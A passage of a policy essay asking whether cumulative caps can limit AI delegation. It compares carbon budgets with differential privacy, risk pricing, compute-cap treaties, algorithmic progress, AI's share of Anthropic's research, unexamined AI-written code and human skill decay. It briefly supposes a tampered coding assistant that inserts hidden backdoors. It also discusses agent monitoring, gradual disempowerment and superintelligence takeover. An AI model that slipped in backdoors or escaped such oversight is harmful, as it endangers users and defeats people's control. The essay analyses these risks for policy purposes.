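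Suppose a hospital sets a total budget of 1 and uses 0.1 of it (ε = 0.1) on each answer. A researcher asks how many patients have diabetes, and the hospital randomly raises or lowers the count by about 10 patients on average. An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in the database can become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the answer. After ten such answers, the outsider can be at most 73% sure, and the hospital has used its whole budget. It must then permanently refuse questions that draw on those records.

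The sum is again an upper bound. If each of the ten questions concerned a different ward and Anna had stayed in only one of them, her actual loss would be at most 0.1, but the simple sum would still count all ten questions against the hospital's budget.

This budget meets all four conditions for a cap on a total. The unit is the same for every question. Losses persist, since nobody can withdraw a published answer. The limit holds regardless of who asks or in what order, and it follows from a mathematical proof. But some operators renew the budget at regular intervals while using the same people's data, which turns it into a rate limit.

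A budget for AI failures could add up risks in the same way. However, the hospital knows ε exactly because it chooses how much noise to add, while an organisation cannot choose the probability that its AI system deploys malicious code.

### Pricing risks that nobody can measure

Gooen concedes in Delegation Risk's *Introduction* that delegation risk is only as good as the estimates behind it. Estimators must also list each possible harm before assigning it a probability, so they can't include harms from abilities they don't know the system has.

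In the research assistant example, if the chance of malicious code is 0.001 rather than 0.0001, the total rises from $1,770 to $2,670, which is over the budget. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.001, an organisation would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 0.0001 it would need about 30,000. These trials would have to resemble real use, and a new version of the model could make them out of date. Past records of human work may not help either, because, as Herrmann and colleagues point out, a capable AI system can face decisions that a person would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

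The damage is uncertain too. Delegation Risk's *Delegation Accounting* imagines a jeweller who gives a courier a key to her office. A courier who notices only the gems adds $10 to her expected loss, while one with the same key who understands the value of her client list adds more than $5,000. The figures are invented, but a company's expected loss could rise in the same way when it upgrades an AI system and leaves its permissions unchanged.

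*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many insurers are excluding AI risk from their policies. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and strains five more. The most basic failure is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist.

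*Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* (2026), by the reinsurer Gen Re, describes a case in which 4,000 of an insurer's 10,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has tampered with its model so that it recommends code with a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has records of such an event, so there is no usable probability for it. The insurer can still calculate the most it could have to pay, which is 4,000 policies at $2 million each, or $8 billion. It could limit that sum by selling fewer policies to users of the same assistant. But the total is limited only because each policy has a maximum payment, and most delegation has no such maximum.

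Gradual disempowerment is even harder to price. In the earlier example of the town council, an accountant could estimate the cost of a badly planned bus route or a wrong figure in the budget. But the most important loss is that of people's say over how the town is run. That loss has no date or market price, and no single step causes it. The accountant would probably record a near-zero chance of it at each step, and the entries would add up to very little even as the council lost control.

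The loss of control does not require the AI system to fail, either. A more reliable system has a lower expected loss per task, so the same budget allows more delegation. Suppose the council follows Gooen's advice and cuts its cap by 10% a year, while better models halve the expected loss per task every year. The number of tasks it may delegate then grows by 80% a year (0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8). After ten years, the cap would be about a third of its original size, but the council could delegate more than 350 times as many tasks as at the start.

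## Caps on computing power

An inspector with access to a data centre can count its chips, whereas nobody can observe an expected loss. Computing power is the AI quantity most like fuel, because every AI system runs on hardware that somebody has to make, buy and power. It also comes from very few firms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. China is building its own supply chain, but governments could still monitor most production at a handful of sites.

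A cap on computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than a cap on expected loss. Whether it would limit delegation depends on which computation it counts.

### Training a model and running it

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The European Union's legal definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. The number of operations measures the amount of computation, while operations per second measure its speed. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand H100s at full speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

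Developers use computation to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers (called parameters, or weights) until it performs well. They and their customers then use a little more computation each time the model answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and about 2 × 10¹⁴ to write a letter of 1,000 tokens. Writing 30 billion such letters would use as much computation as training the model.

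Only the computation used to run a model, not to train it, reflects how much work people delegate. Training takes the same amount of computation whether an insurer then uses the model to write one letter or a million. Even the computation used to run a model is a rough measure of delegation, because a consequential decision, such as rejecting a loan application, can take far fewer operations than writing a birthday poem.

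### What the law counts

Current laws set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers of models above it to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

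The "cumulative" measure in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act adds up the computation behind a single model, not across models. According to a recital of the Act, the sum covers all the activities that go into training the model and serves as an approximation of what the model can do. The law sets no maximum. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, using 9 × 10²⁵ in total, without crossing the threshold. A single model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would cross it, but the company could still train and sell that model if it fulfilled its duties under the Act.

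Lawmakers have good reason to count each model's computation separately. Training a hundred models with 10²⁴ operations each takes as much computation as training one with 10²⁶, but the large model can probably do things that none of the small ones can. Training computation is therefore not interchangeable in the way that tonnes of carbon dioxide are, and a global total would be a poor measure of the danger.

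### Proposals to ban large training runs

Some researchers want to prohibit training runs above a certain size. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals give specific numbers.

| Rule | Training computation for one model | What happens above it |
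|---|---|---|
| EU law | 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties |
| California and New York law | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ operations | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues' proposal | 10²⁴ operations | Ban |

In the essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a limit on training computation that was higher than any existing model had used. He would also forbid anyone to run a system at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. He wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at thinking, because he expects that nobody could control it.

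Aguirre counts all the computation that contributed to a model. If a small model is trained on text generated by a larger one, the larger model's training counts towards the small one's limit. This closes a loophole, but if ten small models learn from the same large one, the large model's training is counted in full for each of them. Adding up these figures would overstate the world's total computation. Carbon accounts avoid this double counting by assigning each tonne to one country.

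Aguirre also suggests that chips could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence, with each licence permitting a set number of operations. He proposes these licences to enforce his limits and switch systems off, but a regulator could in principle use them to impose a true cumulative budget on computation.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is stricter. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster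 could break the ban only very slowly.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they cap computing power instead. They set the cap low because nobody knows which scale is dangerous, and going too far might be irreversible. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing power as they would allow.

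They concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. The United States and China also lacked the political will to sign it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. If slowing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for how much AI research is automated and encourage companies that cross them to move resources into safer work.

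### Why these caps would not limit delegation

Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing models. Under their treaty, a bank could still let a 2025 model decide every loan application, and a government could let it draft every regulation. The treaty might prevent a superintelligence from taking over but still allow gradual disempowerment to continue.

One clause of the treaty comes closer to a limit on running computation, because it would let the governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, to stop countries from stockpiling them. Chips typically last only a few years, so the number in use would level off, as methane in the atmosphere does when emissions are steady. It would settle at yearly production multiplied by chip lifetime. If factories made 5 million chips a year and each lasted four years, about 20 million would be in use. The cap would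 limit how much AI the world could run at once, but not the total over time.

Another proposal would probably increase delegation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and devote no more than 15% of it to research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. In their illustration, a company cuts such research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company then improves its models more slowly but has far more computing power for its customers' work.

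### How much the same computation buys

A cap on training could still help control delegation indirectly, by limiting which tasks AI can do at all. This would work only if a given amount of computation produced roughly the same ability from year to year, but it produces more as developers find better training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year.

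The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) explains that this estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and measures only pre-training, the main first phase of training, not the later phases in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never evaluated on the same test. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. According to the full MIRI post, a more direct method in the paper's appendix gives estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, though Ho and colleagues consider that method quite unreliable.

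MIRI used much the same direct method and got 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. This method measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability somebody has already achieved. For each level of ability, MIRI found the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and fitted a line through them over time. The median of these lines gives 16 times a year and a weighted average gives nearly 60. One of Alibaba's Qwen models used roughly a tenth of the training computation of another released about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it.

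Catching up is often easier than advancing, because a new model can learn from the outputs of a better one and developers already know that the goal is achievable. Critics of MIRI's estimate also argued that newer models may have been trained specifically for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to running. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports results for individual levels that range from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 30,000 per year. Its overall judgement is a factor of about 20 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

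*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI considers all such estimates very uncertain, and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. Better data may account for most of the reduction.

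If progress multiplies the value of each operation by g every year, a cap of C operations has this equivalent after t years:

equivalent computation at today's efficiency = C × gᵗ

For a cap of 10²⁶ operations over four years, this gives:

| Progress per year | What the cap buys, at today's efficiency | Lower cap that would offset the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10³⁰ | 10²² |
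| 16 times | 6.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

If the computation needed to build a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers who obey the cap could after four years build a model that would once have taken 81 times as much computation. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, that multiple is 10,000. The last two rows probably stretch the estimates too far, because both rates describe how quickly developers catch up with existing models, and nobody has trained a model with anything like 10³⁰ operations. If a cap held everywhere, there would also be no new, larger models to learn from.

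The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide stays nearly constant by comparison. If that warming tripled every year, the 130 billion tonnes left for 1.5°C would shrink after four years to 1.6 billion, or about two weeks of emissions, even if nobody emitted anything in that time. The comparison is imperfect because a model that embodies 81 times as much computation need not do 81 times as much harm. But nobody has measured how harm rises with computation, so a regulator would have to estimate two uncertain relations, while a carbon budget requires only one.

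A cap might slow the drift. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency by 10 to 50 times at large scale. It also reports that some other methods help little or make results worse at small scale. Researchers who could train only small models would benefit less from such methods and might never discover some of them.

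Models also become more efficient to run, by a factor of about 3 each year, according to an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues cited in the full MIRI post. The estimate excludes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. At that rate, under a fixed cap on the computation used to run models, people could delegate about 81 times as much of the same work after four years.

### Lowering the cap

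Defenders of compute caps reply that a regulator can lower them as methods improve. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold as technology changes. Aguirre also allows for lower caps, as do Scher and colleagues.

If methods improved by a steady factor of 3 each year, cutting the cap by two thirds each year would offset the progress. But the regulator would have to know the rate. If it cut the cap by two thirds each year while methods improved sixfold, the models permitted after four years would be equivalent to models trained today with 16 times the computation the original cap allowed. Sudden advances would be even harder to match. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

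The regulator would also need the authority to act. In the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Either country could therefore block any lasting reduction. A treaty would avoid this if it lowered the cap automatically unless both countries agreed to stop the reduction.

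Enforcement would also become harder every year. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If that limit also fell threefold each year, it would drop below one chip within three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this unacceptable, so they would also ban research into more efficient training. They think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their cap on computing power therefore depends on restricting knowledge, and the carbon budget has no equivalent restriction.

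In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting ability directly, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer can check this repeatedly during training and stop when the model reaches the limit. Better methods would affect the score, so nobody would have to estimate algorithmic progress to keep the limit up to date. But developers would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at acting in the world.

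### What remains after training

Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after somebody emits it, but a computing operation is over in an instant. If a company trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and then deleted every copy, the computation would do no further harm unless the company had learned dangerous methods from it. If the company published the weights instead, people could copy the model and run it for decades.

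Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the limit in their treaty by mid-2025. The treaty would not recall those with public weights, since nobody could find all the copies, and would only restrict further training. A budget that added up past operations would count a deleted model the same as a published one, and a published model that sat unused the same as one that handled the paperwork of a million offices.

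## The share of AI developers' work done by AI

The share of an organisation's work that AI does is a more direct measure of delegation than computing power, which is only a rough guide. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its own staff. In September 2026 it introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

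### The R&D Automation Index

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Epoch AI did this for AI research, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Anthropic applied the same scale to its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages. Its own models then made the ratings.

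| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI alone, with no person involved | none |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction | at least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People do most or all of it | under 10% |

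Anthropic published the 26% figure and a combined figure of more than 90% for the two middle levels. The other shares can be derived from these two figures. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

If a training run keeps crashing, a researcher working at AL3 tells Claude which tests to run and decides what to try next. At AL4 she asks Claude to find the cause, and it chooses the tests itself. At AL5 Claude would notice the crash, fix it and put the fix into use without anyone asking.

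The ratings come from a model reading Slack messages, so they cover only work that somebody wrote about, and they may overstate Claude's contribution when an engineer writes that Claude fixed a bug. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate August than it used for February, the change of model could account for part of the rise. These errors probably can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but they make the exact figure doubtful.

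METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since checked the broader claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers remained in control. These findings are consistent with an index that shows a lot of supervised work and no fully autonomous work, but they don't confirm the 26%.

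Readers also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR's researchers disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

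The index improves on some earlier evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also said the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A scale with several levels can at least show that intermediate stage.

### Code and conversations

Developers have a longer record of publishing the share of code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that it can trace to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20%.

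By September the figure was more than 90%, according to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define the "contributions" it counted, so this share may not be comparable with the earlier one. Anthropic also sells Claude as a programming tool, which gives it a reason to advertise a high number. Google's reported share of new code written by AI has risen from 25% to 50% and then 75%.

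AI can write a large share of the code without contributing a large share of the progress. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's figures vary widely with the measure used. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The models improved only 1.9 times as fast as before.

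Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how customers use Claude. The first edition classified 57% of use as augmentation, where a person and Claude work together, and 43% as automation, where Claude performs the task directly. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Axios (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025) that the difference between delegating a task fully and "batting the ball back and forth" was subtle. Anthropic (2026) later added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, based on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts. The data cover only people's use of Claude, so they can't show how much work those people do without it.

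### Why shares do not add up to a total

A share is a level between 0 and 100%, so adding shares from different periods produces nothing meaningful. Suppose AI does 10% of a company's tasks in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The shares add up to 60%, but if the company completed 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tasks in those years, AI did 100 + 400 + 1,500 = 2,000 of the 8,000, or 25%. Calculating a total requires multiplying each share by the number of tasks in that period, and the result counts unequal tasks equally.

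Delegation can also increase greatly while AI's share of the work stays constant, because the total amount of work can grow. Suppose an AI developer makes 4,000 technical decisions a month, such as changes to code or choices of training data, and AI leads a quarter of them. The developer's staff can carefully examine all 1,000 of the AI-led decisions. A year later, the developer makes 40,000 decisions a month and AI still leads a quarter of them, but staff can carefully examine only 1,000 of those 10,000.

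| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Decisions led by AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI's share | 25% | 25% |
| AI-led decisions that a person examines | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-led decisions that nobody examines | 0 | 9,000 |

Anyone watching only the share would conclude that nothing had changed.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote a little over 80% of it. Claude therefore wrote about 6.4 times as much code per engineer as an engineer's entire output in 2024. In the third quarter, the typical engineer merged over 45 times as much as in 2024 and Claude wrote about 90% of it, or at least 40 times the 2024 output. Claude's share rose by only about ten percentage points between the two quarters, while the amount of code it wrote per engineer grew roughly sixfold.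 This estimate is approximate, since Anthropic may have measured the two quarters differently. Claude's total output grew faster still, because the company was also hiring. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, increased more than 250 times between January and September 2026.

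AI can increase its share of a developer's work without taking over tasks that people were doing. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened.

A share also depends on how people divide the work into tasks. If an engineer splits one job for Claude into ten smaller ones, Claude's share of the tasks rises even though it does no more work. Epoch AI's scale measures how much of a task AI does, regardless of how much depends on the task.

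An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the last problem. Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment, so AI did nearly all the work as measured by hours or number of tasks. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and those few decisions determined what the agents worked toward.

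Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some of that judgement. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked a Claude model to propose the next step from the same point. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the proposed step 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the person had chosen well, it preferred the proposed step only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but it can't yet match her good decisions. If it becomes able to, letting it choose the direction of research might add only a percentage point or two to the share of work done by AI.

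### Taking the work back

The share of AI developers' work done by AI can fall as quickly as it rises, because a company can revoke an AI system's access in an afternoon. This differs from carbon dioxide, since no government can remove a decade of emissions from the air by issuing an instruction. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had withdrawn its staff's access to a model that works on long tasks, and had later restored it. Staff could not give the model any work in the meantime. Anthropic also expects its own measurements to shift if AI developers agree to slow down.

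Stopping the AI would be much easier than continuing the same work without it. If Anthropic's engineers went back to writing code at their 2024 pace, the company would need about 45 times as many of them to produce the same number of lines. It would not need all those lines, but it would still have to abandon much of its current work. People who have spent a year supervising AI may also have lost some of the skill they would need. One employee told colleagues about going roughly five months without writing any code.

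After withdrawing an AI's access, a company still has the code the AI wrote, the models the company trained with that code, and the procedures the AI wrote for running both.

### Work that nobody has examined

This material, particularly the part that no person has examined, is a better candidate than the share for a stock that accumulates. In the example above, the developer adds 9,000 unexamined decisions a month, or 108,000 a year, once its work has sped up.

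Published figures are not enough to work out how large this stock is at any real company. Infobae notes that Anthropic did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website and missed the rest.

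Anthropic's monitoring of its agents suggests how little of their work people could read. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes around 50 of them, or about one in 2,000, to a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour rather than faulty code, and engineers also read some of Claude's work as part of their jobs.

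Over the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often. The company treats this as evidence that the code works, but interventions would also fall if busy engineers looked less closely. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, but another Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so this figure does not settle which explanation is right.

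Code that nobody has examined can still be good. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that by mid-2026 Claude's code was about as good as theirs, including in how easily another engineer could understand it and build on it. Long before AI wrote any code, companies relied on old programs that no current employee had read. But code can be easy to understand without anyone actually understanding it. Anthropic quotes an employee as saying that, on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

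The stock of unexamined decisions can shrink, because engineers can review a program long after Claude wrote it, even a year later, and companies delete or replace old code. If the developer in the example replaces its code after two years on average and changes nothing else, the stock levels off at 9,000 × 24 = 216,000 decisions, by the same equation as for methane. Review alone would be slow. If the developer stopped using AI after one year at the faster pace, its reviewers would need nine years to work through the 108,000 decisions it had built up, at 1,000 a month.

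Automated review is faster, but it reduces the number of bugs in the code rather than the amount of code that no person understands. As with the office that lets AI both write and check its letters, it may also miss the mistakes that the AI that wrote the code tends to make, especially if the same model does both jobs.

Some effects also outlast the code that caused them. Claude generates and processes data for training later versions of Claude. Suppose it writes a program that selects training data, and the program wrongly discards examples in which a model admits uncertainty. An engineer who finds the fault a year later can correct the program in an hour, but any model trained on that data may still be overconfident, and so may its successor if that model helped to produce the successor's training data. The developer would have to retrain the models to remove these effects.

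A cap on unexamined work would therefore apply to something that partly persists, but the units counted would still differ in importance. An unread line of code matters less in a program that formats charts than in one that selects training data, and a simple count would treat both lines the same.

### What a ceiling on the share could do

A ceiling could limit the share directly. Fist and Khan's proposal to set thresholds for how much AI research is automated works roughly this way. A company that delegated 25% of its work every year could continue indefinitely under a 25% ceiling, but it would eventually exhaust any fixed total of delegated tasks, even if people examined every task and the company could take them all back.

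A ceiling also ties the amount of delegation to the amount of work that people still lead. If people lead H tasks and the ceiling is s, AI may lead at most

H × s ÷ (1 − s)

tasks. A ceiling of 25% permits one AI-led task for every three that people lead. If people lead 3,000 tasks a month and cannot manage more, AI may lead 1,000, however capable it becomes. A cumulative budget of 100,000 tasks would not guarantee people any continuing role, since the company could use it all in one month and let AI lead everything during that month.

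The protection depends on what counts as work that people lead. In the example where all decisions grew tenfold, the developer stayed at 25% because people who direct AI closely can also get through far more work. At Anthropic, at least 64% of the work was already at AL3 in August 2026, and a ceiling on AL4 alone would not limit that work. A company near the ceiling could also reclassify AI-led tasks as collaborative by having staff approve a few more steps, or create trivial tasks for people to lead. An outside auditor would have to check the ratings, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

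A developer could stop unexamined work from piling up with a rate limit, accepting no more work from AI each month than its staff can examine. No ceiling on AI's share of the work would do this. In the example, the rate limit would be 1,000 decisions a month, whatever share of the total they represent. The developer would have to forgo nine tenths of its AI-led decisions or hire ten times as many reviewers.

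## Skills people lose when AI does the task

Reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they know the work well enough to recognise them. That knowledge is also a stock, which people build up by practising and lose when they stop, so delegation could reduce it even if the AI system worked perfectly. A cumulative budget would suit this harm if the loss depended on how much people had delegated in total. Evidence from pilots, doctors and programmers suggests that the loss depends more on how recently they practised and whether they ever learned the skill.

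### Pilots who rely on automation

Airlines faced this problem decades before hospitals did. In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months and retested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls but had become much worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who keep flying.

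Researchers put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still steer mostly well, although only two ever practised with all the steering aids off. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer and noticing that an instrument had failed. Performance on these mental tasks was related to how often a pilot's thoughts drifted from the flight while the automation was on, so supervising the automation attentively may preserve some of the skill. Mental skills also fade faster than physical ones in other kinds of work, according to research reviewed in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*.

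Hand-flying skill does fade, though. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a simulated landing approach, which they flew by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Casner and colleagues had counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, which may be why they found less decline.

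Recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience did. If the same is true of delegation, a pilot's lifetime total of automated hours is a poor guide to how well she can fly today. Her recent automated hours would matter most, just as methane's warming effect depends mostly on recent emissions.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

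The software was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided procedures with procedures from the three months before the software arrived.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
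| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, their adenoma detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before.

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if their three months before AI had been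 unusually good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, and nothing else changed except that they got worse without it, detection with AI should have risen above 28.4%. It was lower, though possibly by chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already become worse. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

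Lack of practice is unlikely to have caused the fall, because the doctors performed only about 18% fewer unaided procedures in the second period than in the first. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how they looked at the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused when it is off. Such a habit could form within weeks and might disappear just as quickly.

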